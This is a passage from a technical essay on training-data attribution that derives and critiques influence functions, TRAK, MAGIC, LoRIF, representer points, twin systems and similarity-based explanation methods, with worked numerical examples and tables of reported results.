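### Deriving the influence function

The remaining unknown is $d\theta/d\varepsilon$. Statisticians derived it in the 1970s to check how sensitive an estimate is to single observations, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning. That version is for an ordinary network, where the loss on each example (a number that is high when the prediction is bad) involves no other examples.

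Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss,

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta).$$

At the lowest point the ground is level, so the gradient of $R$ is zero. If example $z$ counts $1+\varepsilon$ times, the lowest point moves to $\theta_\varepsilon$, where

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0 .$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

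$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\frac1n\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R$. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction as the weights move away from its minimum. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ points towards weights that fit $z$ worse, and the minus sign means that giving $z$ more importance moves the weights the other way. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ makes the move larger in directions where the loss on the other examples rises slowly.

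The weights term is therefore

$$-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta F^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

and this is the influence function for the output $F$. Since removal is the case $\varepsilon=-1$, the same number estimates the output with $z$ in training minus the output without it.

The approximation is easy to check for a model that learns only an average. With the values 2, 4 and 9 and half the squared error as the loss, $\hat\theta$ is 5 and $H$ is 1. For the value 9, the formula gives an effect of $(9-5)/3=1.33$. The average without 9 is 3, so the true effect is $5-3=2$. The results differ because the formula divides by $n$ where exact removal would divide by $n-1$, a difference that is very small with a thousand values.

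The main practical difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Koh and Liang never write it out. They compute $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta F$ approximately by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. They do this once per query, after which each training example needs only its own gradient and one dot product. To test the estimates on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

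They also compared influence with plain similarity, using a linear classifier that separates 1s from 7s. Judged by similarity, every training image of a 7 looked helpful for recognising a test image of a 7. The influence function showed that many of them were harmful, because the model would have done better on the test image without them. In a memory-based predictor, a stored 7 could likewise add support for the right label even though training on it had made the encoder slightly worse for that query.

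### Examples that appear in each other's losses

The derivation assumes that $z$ affects only one term of the training loss. This is false for memory-based predictors, because each example also serves as a neighbour for others during training. TabR retrieves 96 neighbours for every row, so on average a row affects the losses of 96 other rows as well as its own.

For a weighted vote, the extra terms have a simple form. Let $P_j$ be the probability that the vote gives to example $j$'s correct label when $j$ itself is left out, and let $L_j=-\log P_j$. If e has read weight $w_{je}$ in that vote, then

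$$\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial\varepsilon}=\begin{cases} -\,w_{je}\,\dfrac{1-P_j}{P_j} & \text{if } e \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label}\\[2mm] \;\;\,w_{je} & \text{if they have different labels.}\end{cases}$$

The full response of the weights is then

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-\frac1n H^{-1}\Big[\nabla_\theta L_e+\sum_{j\neq e}\nabla_\theta \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial\varepsilon}\Big].$$

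A standard influence calculation would keep only $\nabla_\theta L_e$, which describes how training changed the encoder so that other examples predict e correctly. The sum describes how training changed the encoder because of e's votes in predicting the other examples. If e is mislabelled, for instance, its vote raises the loss of every correctly labelled example nearby, and training moves their vectors away from e's. A calculation without the sum would miss most of this effect.

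Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, include such terms without deriving them case by case. They compute the gradient of the entire training loss at the finished weights, once with the example and once without it, and use the difference in place of $\nabla L(z)$. The difference accounts for every loss that involves the example.

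They tested it on three tasks with this kind of loss: predicting survival times, placing the members of a social network in a vector space, and ranking items for a search query. The table compares the estimates with actual retraining. Its middle column shows how well two rounds of retraining with different random seeds agreed, which is roughly the best any estimate could do.

| Task and dataset | Estimate against retraining | Retraining against retraining | Time to retrain | Time to estimate |
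|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 24 min | 2.4 s |
| Survival, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 | 225 min | 12.3 s |
| Social network, Karate | 0.407 | 0.419 | 204 min | 109 min |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 | 52 min | 2.6 min |
| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 | 660 min | 2.8 min |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the estimates match retraining in every setting. That conclusion is fair for the survival and social network settings, where randomness in training limits the values in both columns. In the ranking tasks, retraining was almost perfectly repeatable, so the gap there comes from error in the estimates. All of these models were small, with one or two layers.

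*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) studies a related loss, which trains a model to give an image and its caption similar vectors and to push apart the vectors of mismatched pairs. Each pair is a correct match in its own loss and a mismatch in the losses of others. The paper derives a separate influence function for each role and combines them. Separating the roles of a stored entry would also be useful, since an example could help train the encoder but be harmful as a neighbour, or the reverse.

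These methods estimate only the weights term. Deng and colleagues assume that the output depends on the training data through the weights alone, so for a memory-based predictor we still have to add the memory term. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of both terms together. A small experiment could measure them by retraining a model like TabR without a given row, then running it once with the row in its memory and once without. But the effect of a single row may be smaller than the random variation between training runs, a problem that also complicated the early tests of influence functions.

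### Why early estimates failed on deep networks

The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Koh and Liang also reported good agreement with retraining for one small image network, but *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found weaker agreement for other networks.

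Basu and colleagues began with a network for the Iris dataset (measurements of flowers) that was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Since the Hessian was exact, numerical shortcuts can't explain these failures. They attributed much of the error to curvature, because a straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate after a short distance when the loss curves sharply.

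Their reference values, the effects they measured by retraining, were also noisy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The reason for the fragility was still unclear, so in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) went back over the experiments and examined how influence functions are validated.

Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a different explanation, which is that researchers had been comparing the estimates with the wrong thing. For deep networks, people don't use the true Hessian, which may have no inverse. They replace it with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ (the Gauss–Newton matrix) keeps only part of the curvature and the damping $\lambda$ guarantees an inverse. With this replacement the formula is the exact derivative of the solution to another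 problem:

$$\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the finished model's weights, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. To solve this problem, we start from the finished model and change how well it fits $z$, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. The solution, called the proximal Bregman response function, doesn't require retraining from scratch.

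This became the usual justification for influence functions on large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) both rely on it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) devote a section of their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to it. I think the justification is only partial.

Tracing an output to stored examples suits a developer who wants to know which examples support the finished model's answer. A data owner who wants to know how the model would have turned out if a record had been left out needs the effect of retraining without that record, which can differ from the tracing result.

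Random variation between training runs is a separate difficulty. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so they produce different models. If $\hat f$ is the predicted output and $f$ the output of a newly trained model, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

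In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use this split to show that no attribution method can remove the variance, because the data didn't cause it. They avoid the problem by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so the retraining effect has a single value for the model being explained.

### Scoring the estimators

Checking single removals is slow and noisy, so researchers now mostly remove many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, train a model on each, and record its output $f(S_j)$. Then use the attribution scores $\tau_i$ to predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset:

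$$g(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i, \qquad \mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big(\{f(S_j)\},\{g(S_j)\}\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted outputs. A method's LDS is the average of $\rho$ over many queries, and estimating it takes 100 to 500 trained models. For a memory-based predictor, each retrained model's memory would also have to exclude the examples left out of its training set. Otherwise the test would cover only the weights term.

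Linear datamodels do well on this measure because they fit the scores $\tau_i$ directly to the outputs of retrained models, but they may need tens or hundreds of thousands of those models. The other estimators are meant to come close with less computation. TracIn (2020) and SOURCE (2024) use records of the training run. Li, Le and colleagues designed the most recent estimator, *LoRIF* (2026), for very large models.

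| Method | What it computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Derivative at the end of training, as if at a minimum | Many Hessian products per query |
| TracIn | Agreement between the gradients of example and query, added up over saved checkpoints | Checkpoints, and gradients at each one |
| SOURCE | Derivative through training, with the curvature held constant within each of a few segments | Checkpoints, and a curvature estimate per segment |
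| TRAK | Removal effect in a linear model that imitates the network | A handful of trained models |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative through one fixed training run | A pass back through the whole run for each output |
| LoRIF | Damped influence function on compressed gradients | One pass over the data, then a stored index |

TRAK describes each training example by the gradient of the network's output, compressed by a random projection. It then treats the network as a logistic regression on these vectors, for which statisticians have long had a good removal formula:

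$$\tau_i=\frac{(1-p_i)\;q^\top A\,u_i}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\;u_i^\top A\,u_i}, \qquad A=\Big(\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,u_j u_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $q$ is the query's vector, $u_i$ is example $i$'s vector, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to example $i$'s correct label. The matrix $A$ serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian in the influence function. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty has a score close to zero, because further training on it would barely change the weights. Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on image and text classifiers while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

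MAGIC computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's importance without these approximations. Training is a long sequence of small updates, each of which depends on the importance of the examples in its batch, so MAGIC can apply the chain rule back through every update. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by leaving out a random 1% of the training data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, its LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. Some of the gap is probably because MAGIC predicts the outcome of one fixed training run, while methods such as TRAK aim to predict the average over many runs.

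MAGIC makes the same straight-line estimate as the classical influence function, but with the correct slope and without random variation between runs. Since it predicts the outcome almost perfectly, the straight line can't have been the main cause of the earlier failures, at least for removals of this size. MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, so developers have to modify many standard training procedures before using it.

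A high LDS is fairly weak evidence that the score for any single example is accurate. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so the test checks sums of 500 effects, and errors on individual images can cancel out. Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that a list of the examples with the highest influence scores can fill up with near-duplicates. They instead score a group of examples by how much more uncertain the prediction would become without the group, which favours groups whose members supply different information. For a single example, this score has no sign, so it can't show whether the example supported or opposed the output.

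LoRIF reduces the amount of data that must be stored. Fast methods keep a compressed gradient for every training example and read them all back for each batch of queries. For a small language model with 233,000 examples, an earlier method called LoGRA took 211 seconds for 1,000 queries and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. In each layer the gradient is a grid of numbers, and Li and colleagues approximate the grid by the product of one column and one row. A 100 by 100 grid then needs 200 stored numbers instead of 10,000. Together with a similar compression of the curvature matrix, this cut the time to 7 seconds.

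Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Calculating the LDS would mean fine-tuning the model hundreds of times, so they report the tail-patch score, which takes less computation. It tests whether a little extra training on the top-ranked examples makes the model more likely to give the answer in question. LoRIF scored up to 2.2 times as high as LoGRA. This is evidence that the top-ranked examples can teach the answer, but the model might have learned it just as well from other examples.

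### Attribution decay

Even a perfect estimate may be close to zero for every example. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that this is usual for image generators trained on large datasets. They studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image. These models have no explicit memory, so the training images act only through the weights.

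To avoid retraining a model for every image, Dai and Gifford built each generator as an ensemble, a set of smaller models whose predictions they average. Each training image gets its own code of 0s and 1s, with one digit per model, and a model trains on the image only if its digit is 1. All the codes contain the same number of 1s. To remove an image, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it and generate the picture again from the same noise.

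With four members and two 1s in each code, there are six codes. Removing the image with code 1100 switches off members 1 and 2. Every other image is still represented in at least one of the remaining members, because no two images share a code. The image with code 1010, for example, is still represented in member 3. The number of codes grows very quickly with the size of the ensemble. Most ensembles in Dai and Gifford's earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), had 22 members, which is enough for 705,432 images if half the digits in each code are 1s.

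Switching off half the members also changes how much the remaining images influence the picture, so a large change in the picture doesn't prove that the removed image caused it. A small change is more informative, because the picture barely changed despite a larger disturbance than the loss of one image.

For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed every training image in turn and recorded the largest resulting change, which they call the counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius fell as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay. A power law fitted the trend well when they measured change in pixels ($R^2$ of 0.85) and less well when they measured change in content (0.59). The radius also fell as the training set grew when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

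Dai and Gifford divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the fraction removed was the same at every dataset size. The radius still fell as the dataset grew, so the decline is not fully explained by one image being a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. They also retrained 1,280 ordinary models, each with one image missing, and again found a decline between 256 and 1,024 training images. At larger sizes the evidence comes only from ensembles.

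"Unattributable" mostly means that the largest change was small. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, where a picture can stay exactly the same, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures did not change, whichever training image the researchers removed. Dai and Gifford note that commercial models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million.

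The finding also weakens explanations by similarity. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated picture to the training image it most resembled, generated the picture again without that image's influence, and checked whether the new picture still resembled it most. It did so more often with larger training sets, so the resemblance didn't depend on the model having seen the image. For example, a picture from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, and the picture hardly changed when they removed all of Jones's work.

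The output can still depend entirely on a group of training images even though no single image makes a difference, as with the 96 patients who share a diagnosis. Dai and Gifford limit their claim to individual images, people and artists. They suggest that the decay comes from redundancy, since many images teach the same features and the model can do without any one of them. If so, the same decay should appear in other kinds of model, though they haven't tested this.

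It would carry over to a memory-based predictor only if both terms of the derivative shrank as the dataset grew. The weights term probably does, for the same reasons as in an image generator. The memory term doesn't contain the factor $1/n$, so it need not shrink. A model that reads a fixed number of neighbours gives each of them a substantial read weight however large the memory is, so deleting one has a small effect only if the remaining entries, including the replacement, lead to the same answer. That is likely for a common diagnosis with thousands of similar records, but unlikely for a rare disease with one matching record, which could decide the prediction in a memory of any size. Researchers could test the memory effect without retraining, by deleting entries from memories of different sizes and rerunning the predictions.

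## Can a network without a memory be explained by its training examples?

Most neural networks have no memory from which examples can be deleted. Once training ends, erasing the training set changes none of the network's predictions. Developers still explain these predictions by searching the training set for examples that resemble the query and showing the closest ones beside the prediction.

The results of a similarity search can look identical to a list of read weights. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives A a probability of 0.725, and a search afterwards returns e1 to e5 in order of similarity. Deleting e1 from the file moves e2 to the top of the list but leaves the probability at 0.725. In the five-entry vote, the same deletion lowered the probability to 0.542. In a network without a memory, every training example has a deletion effect of zero and can have affected the output only through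 the weights. The similar examples may or may not be the influential ones.

### Case-based explanation and twin systems

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving similar past ones. According to the survey *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), Shin and colleagues in Korea seem to have been the first to pair it explicitly with a neural network for explanation. They relied on the network for accuracy and used the nearest past cases to explain its output. Caruana and colleagues proposed something similar for medicine in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods* (1999), using the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases. With a neural network, this means recording the hidden units' activations for every training case and for the new case, then showing the training cases whose activations are closest to those of the new case.

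Researchers then disagreed about how to measure closeness. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) distinguishes global methods, which extract one set of feature weights from the network and use it for every query, from local methods, which find a new set for each query. It reports that Keane and Kenny's literature review found 21 earlier pairings of a network with a case-based system. Kenny and Keane call such a pair a twin system, and in 2019 presented it as a general way to explain neural networks.

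*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes the measure they use. Most methods compare activations $h_d$ directly. A twin system first multiplies each activation by its connection weight $W_{yd}$ to the predicted class $y$, which gives that feature's contribution to the class score. With Euclidean distance, the squared distance from the query to training example $i$ is then

$$\sum_d W_{yd}^2\,(h_d-h_{id})^2 .$$

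A feature with no weight for the predicted class does not affect the comparison, however much the two examples differ in it. In one case, a network mistook a handwritten 6 for a 1, and the nearest training image by this measure was a 1, which gives a user some idea of what led to the error.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* also reports that contributions help the case-based twin imitate the network's predictions, and treats this as credible evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision process. This conclusion is too strong. The contributions add up to the class score (apart from a constant), so two examples with nearly equal contributions must get nearly equal scores. This would be true even of a training image that barely affected the weights, or an image the network had never seen. The twin identifies examples that the finished network treats alike, without showing which examples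 made it behave that way.

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel search for neighbours at every layer instead of one. They run the training set through a finished network and store each example's vector at each layer. For a query, they find the nearest training examples at each layer, and for each possible label they count the neighbours that have a different one:

$$c_j=\sum_{\text{layers } l}\big|\{i\in N_l : y_i\neq j\}\big| .$$

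Here $N_l$ is the set of neighbours at layer $l$. The method then uses conformal prediction, which compares $c_j$ with the counts that held-out examples get for their true labels. The credibility of label $j$ is the fraction of held-out examples with a count of at least $c_j$. With three layers and five neighbours at each, for example, a query might have 13 neighbours labelled A and two labelled B. The count against A is 2, and if 60 of 100 held-out examples have counts of 2 or more, A has a credibility of 0.6. Card and colleagues' credibility score works in much the same way but uses total raw weights instead of counts.

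The method outputs the most credible label, so it turns a trained network into a memory-based predictor. Deleting a neighbour can change this predictor's output but not the original network's, so the neighbours explain the original network only as well as a twin does.

### An exact sum over training examples

The output of a network without a memory can still split exactly into one term per training example. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) derives such a split from a property of the last layer's weights.

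Let $f_i$ be the vector that reaches the last layer for training example $i$, and let $\Theta$ be that layer's weights, so that the scores before the softmax are $\Theta f_i$. Suppose that training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights in this layer, $\lambda\|\Theta\|^2$. At the optimum the gradient with respect to $\Theta$ is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial(\Theta f_i)}\,f_i^\top+2\lambda\Theta=0 .$$

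Solving for $\Theta$ gives

$$\Theta=\sum_i \alpha_i f_i^\top, \qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial(\Theta f_i)} .$$

The last layer's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training vectors. Multiplying by the query's vector $f_q$ splits the output in the same way:

$$\Theta f_q=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(f_i^\top f_q).$$

Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. It is large when the example resembles the query and has a large $\alpha_i$. With the usual log loss, the entry of $\alpha_i$ for class $j$ is $(y_{ij}-p_{ij})/(2\lambda n)$, where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the example has label $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ij}$ is the model's probability for that label. Similar examples of class $j$ therefore raise the score for class $j$, and similar examples of other classes lower it. The paper calls these examples excitatory and inhibitory, respectively. An example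 whose label the model already predicts with certainty contributes nothing, even if it is identical to the query, whereas in a memory-based vote it might have the highest read weight.

Two training examples are enough to check the result. Let the last layer have one weight, let the vectors be the single numbers 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 3, and let the loss be half the squared error with $\lambda=0.25$. The optimal weight is 1.167, and the two values of $\alpha$ are −0.167 and 0.667. For a query with vector 1, the output of 1.167 splits into −0.167 from the first example and 1.333 from the second. The first example has the same vector as the query, but its share is negative because the model's output for it is above its target. Refitting the weight without the second example would lower the output by 0.5, not by 1.333. A representer value is therefore a share of the output and doesn't measure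 the effect of retraining. It also treats the vectors as given, although every training example helped train the layers that produced them.

Few trained networks satisfy the condition on the last layer, so Yeh and colleagues refit that layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that a method with this requirement could count as part of the model's design, but that refitting allows it to be used after training. On CIFAR-10, refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring all the training images for one query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

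Yeh and colleagues examined a classifier of animal photographs that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for all 12. Each of the four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. They concluded that the model had learned from these images to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appear with something larger.

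### Two faults and a repair

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found two faults in the method. The first is that it explains an altered model. In the refitting step, the original network's probabilities replace the labels, so $\alpha_i$ becomes

$$\alpha_i=\frac{p_i^{\text{original}}-p_i^{\text{refitted}}}{2\lambda n} .$$

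The weight on each example depends on how much the refitted model differs from the original, and that difference changes with the strength of the penalty. Sui and colleagues explained one CIFAR-10 prediction using four penalty strengths between 0.00001 and 0.1, and no training image ranked in the top three with all four.

The second fault is that the ranking hardly depends on the query. Four test images with the same predicted class had the same three training images at the top, in the same order. This happens because $\alpha_i f_i$ varies greatly between training examples, while the vectors of queries in the same class are close together. A training example with a large $\alpha_i f_i$ therefore ranks near the top for every query in that class.

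In the antelope result, a nearly fixed ranking could put the same four images on all 12 lists even if they had no particular connection to those 12 mistakes. Finding the four images was useful for cleaning the data because their labels are misleading, but their repeated appearance is weak evidence about any one prediction.

The repair avoids the penalty. It starts from the original last-layer weights $\Theta^\dagger$ and takes one small step that raises the training loss, which gives nearby weights $\Theta^*$. Training left the gradient close to zero at $\Theta^\dagger$, so a straight-line approximation of the gradient around $\Theta^*$ leads back to the original weights:

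$$\Theta^\dagger\approx\Theta^*-\frac1n\sum_i H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\Theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss for the last layer. Multiplying by $f_q$ and dividing the first term equally among the examples gives example $i$ the score

$$\frac1n\Theta^* f_q-\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\Theta^*)\,f_q .$$

The first part is the same for every training example, so it can't affect the ranking. The second is the influence function for the output, restricted to the last layer and evaluated at $\Theta^*$ instead of $\Theta^\dagger$. Sui and colleagues point out how close the two methods are. After the repair, the score is largely an estimate of a retraining effect rather than a share of the output.

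With the repaired method, the four test images got four different lists, and the list for one image stayed the same when the step size varied by a factor of twenty. The method was also up to 3% better than the alternatives at finding mislabelled examples. These are improvements, but random rankings drawn once for each query would also be varied and stable. The tests don't establish that the listed examples had the largest effects on the predictions.

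### Replacing the network's answer with a vote

A simpler way to get an exact explanation is to explain a different prediction from the network's own. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) present EBE-DNN, which uses the vectors from one layer of a trained network to find the $k$ training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the query, then outputs their most common label. This is an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote with a trained encoder, so each neighbour's share is exactly $1/k$ and the effect of deleting a training example is easy to compute.

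Dong and colleagues tested all 20 convolutional layers of ResNet18, a standard image network. The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of neighbours. On two simple datasets, the vote was often more accurate than the network itself, and the best vectors came from the middle layers. On CIFAR-10, the vote matched the network's accuracy with layers 16 and 19 but did much worse with layer 15.

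The examples change with the layer too. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned pictures with similar colours, and the middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. Some examples from the deepest layers looked quite unlike the photograph but still had wheels and the general form of a land vehicle. The network's prediction uses all the layers in sequence, so none of these sets of examples is obviously the explanation of that prediction.

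Equal accuracy also doesn't mean identical predictions. If the network and the vote are each right on 90% of images, they could still disagree on as many as 20%, and the neighbours would then support an answer that the network didn't give. A user such as a hospital can avoid this problem by acting on the vote instead of the network's output, because the neighbours explain the vote exactly.

### A kernel built from the model

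Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, keep the original network and leave its weights unchanged. Their method, HD-Explain, describes each labelled example $a=(x,y)$ by a vector with two parts:

$$s_a=\big[\nabla_x\log f(x)_y\,,\;\log f(x)\big].$$

The first part shows how the log probability of the example's label responds to small changes in each input feature, and the second lists the log probabilities of all the classes. The method combines these vectors with an ordinary similarity function $k(a,b)$ and its gradients:

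$$\kappa(a,b)=k\,(s_a\cdot s_b)+s_a\cdot\nabla_b k+s_b\cdot\nabla_a k+\nabla_a\cdot\nabla_b k .$$

HD-Explain labels a query with its predicted class and returns the training examples with the highest $\kappa$. For each training example, it stores one number per input feature and one per class, or 3,082 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. Influence functions need a gradient with one number per network weight. Sarvmaili and colleagues compared four methods and judged that only HD-Explain could practically explain a whole ResNet18 on a single graphics processor.

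The formula comes from a statistical test of whether a sample fits a distribution. The average of $\kappa$ over pairs of examples measures the mismatch between the data and the model, and Sarvmaili and colleagues argue that training makes this average small. To apply the test to a classifier, they assume that all inputs are equally likely and treat the label as continuous. They admit that the first assumption "appears hasty" but defend using it to compare real examples.

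A larger gap in the argument is that a small average doesn't explain why the pairs with the largest $\kappa$ should be the ones in which one example supports the other. The score also doesn't measure how training used an example. It can be computed for an image that was never in the training set, and that image could get the highest score. HD-Explain therefore measures similarity as the model's output function defines it. This is more informative than comparing raw pixels, but it doesn't estimate influence.

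### Training a branch to name an example

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, train the network itself to identify a training example. Each training image has a fixed number, its index. Shared layers process the input and feed two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the index. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. In the class-conditional version, the index branch also receives the class and chooses only among the training images of that class. It receives the true class during training and the predicted class afterwards.

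On CIFAR-10, the class-conditional network had a class accuracy of 83.16% and an index accuracy of 99.41%. The index accuracy is for training images, where the correct index is the image's own number, and it shows that the network can recognise an image it has memorised. A new image has no correct index, so this figure can't show whether the branch finds the examples behind a new prediction.

Kayyam and colleagues describe the image with the predicted index as "the training sample most likely to have contributed to the prediction". The design does not support this, because the class output never receives the index. Removing the index branch after training, or randomly renumbering its outputs, would leave every predicted class unchanged. In the class-conditional version, the index depends on the predicted class.

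The shared layers are the only possible link between the two branches, since both branches read features from these layers and both losses help to train them. But the index branch can learn its task almost entirely with parameters that play no part in the class prediction. In one set of MNIST experiments, the branches shared only their first layer, which held 0.0% of the parameters after rounding. Index accuracy on the training images was still between 98.7% and 100%, and class accuracy on test images was at least 99.2%.

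On Fashion-MNIST, the two branches often disagreed on new images. In the largest model with only the first layer shared, the class branch was right on 91.4% of test images, but the top index belonged to an image of the right class only 50.4% of the time. So on at least 41% of test images, the class branch was right while the index branch picked an image of the wrong class. With more layers shared, the index branch's rate rose to between 62% and 64%, which still left a large gap. The index branch in these models could choose from all the classes. The class-conditional version can't show such a disagreement because it chooses only among images from the predicted class.

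Kayyam and colleagues also built a single-branch version in which the index does determine the class. The network predicts an index and then looks up that image's label. The output is therefore the named image's label, although the network never compares that image with the query. This design greatly reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the single-branch network classified 30.3% of images correctly when it learned every image's own index. Classification accuracy rose to 65.1% when training replaced half the targets with the index of another image from the same class, but index accuracy fell from 99.7% to 47.3%.

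The index branch is better suited to helping establish whether a particular image was in the training set. Its confidence separated training images from new ones almost perfectly on four datasets.

### Do similar examples track influence?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of scoring training examples, including distances between inputs, distances between hidden vectors, and several gradient-based scores. They set three tests as minimum requirements, taking the first from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues and designing the other two themselves. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, repeated each test ten times, and scored 500 test cases each time.

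The first test compares the trained model's ranking of training examples with the ranking from a copy with random weights. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the score depends little on what the model learned. The second test checks whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the class the model predicted for the query. For the third test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a new model to separate those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the query's original class. If one large class contains both cats and trucks, a cat that the model places in that class should still be matched with another cat.

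| Score | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Not reliably | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

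*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) reuses the two class tests and notes that, with $C$ classes of equal size, random scores would pass them once in every $C$ queries. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only score that did well on all three tests.

Influence functions did badly because a few training examples have very large gradients and ranked highest for many queries, whatever their class. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by dividing each gradient by its length, but the length affects influence. If two training examples have gradients in the same direction and one gradient is a hundred times longer, both examples get the same cosine similarity, but the estimated effect of removing the one with the longer gradient is a hundred times larger. An odd example from another class may have changed the weights more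 than any other, even if it illustrates the prediction poorly.

The near-perfect score on the class test also owes something to the formula. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the cosine similarity of two gradients is

$$\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x'),$$

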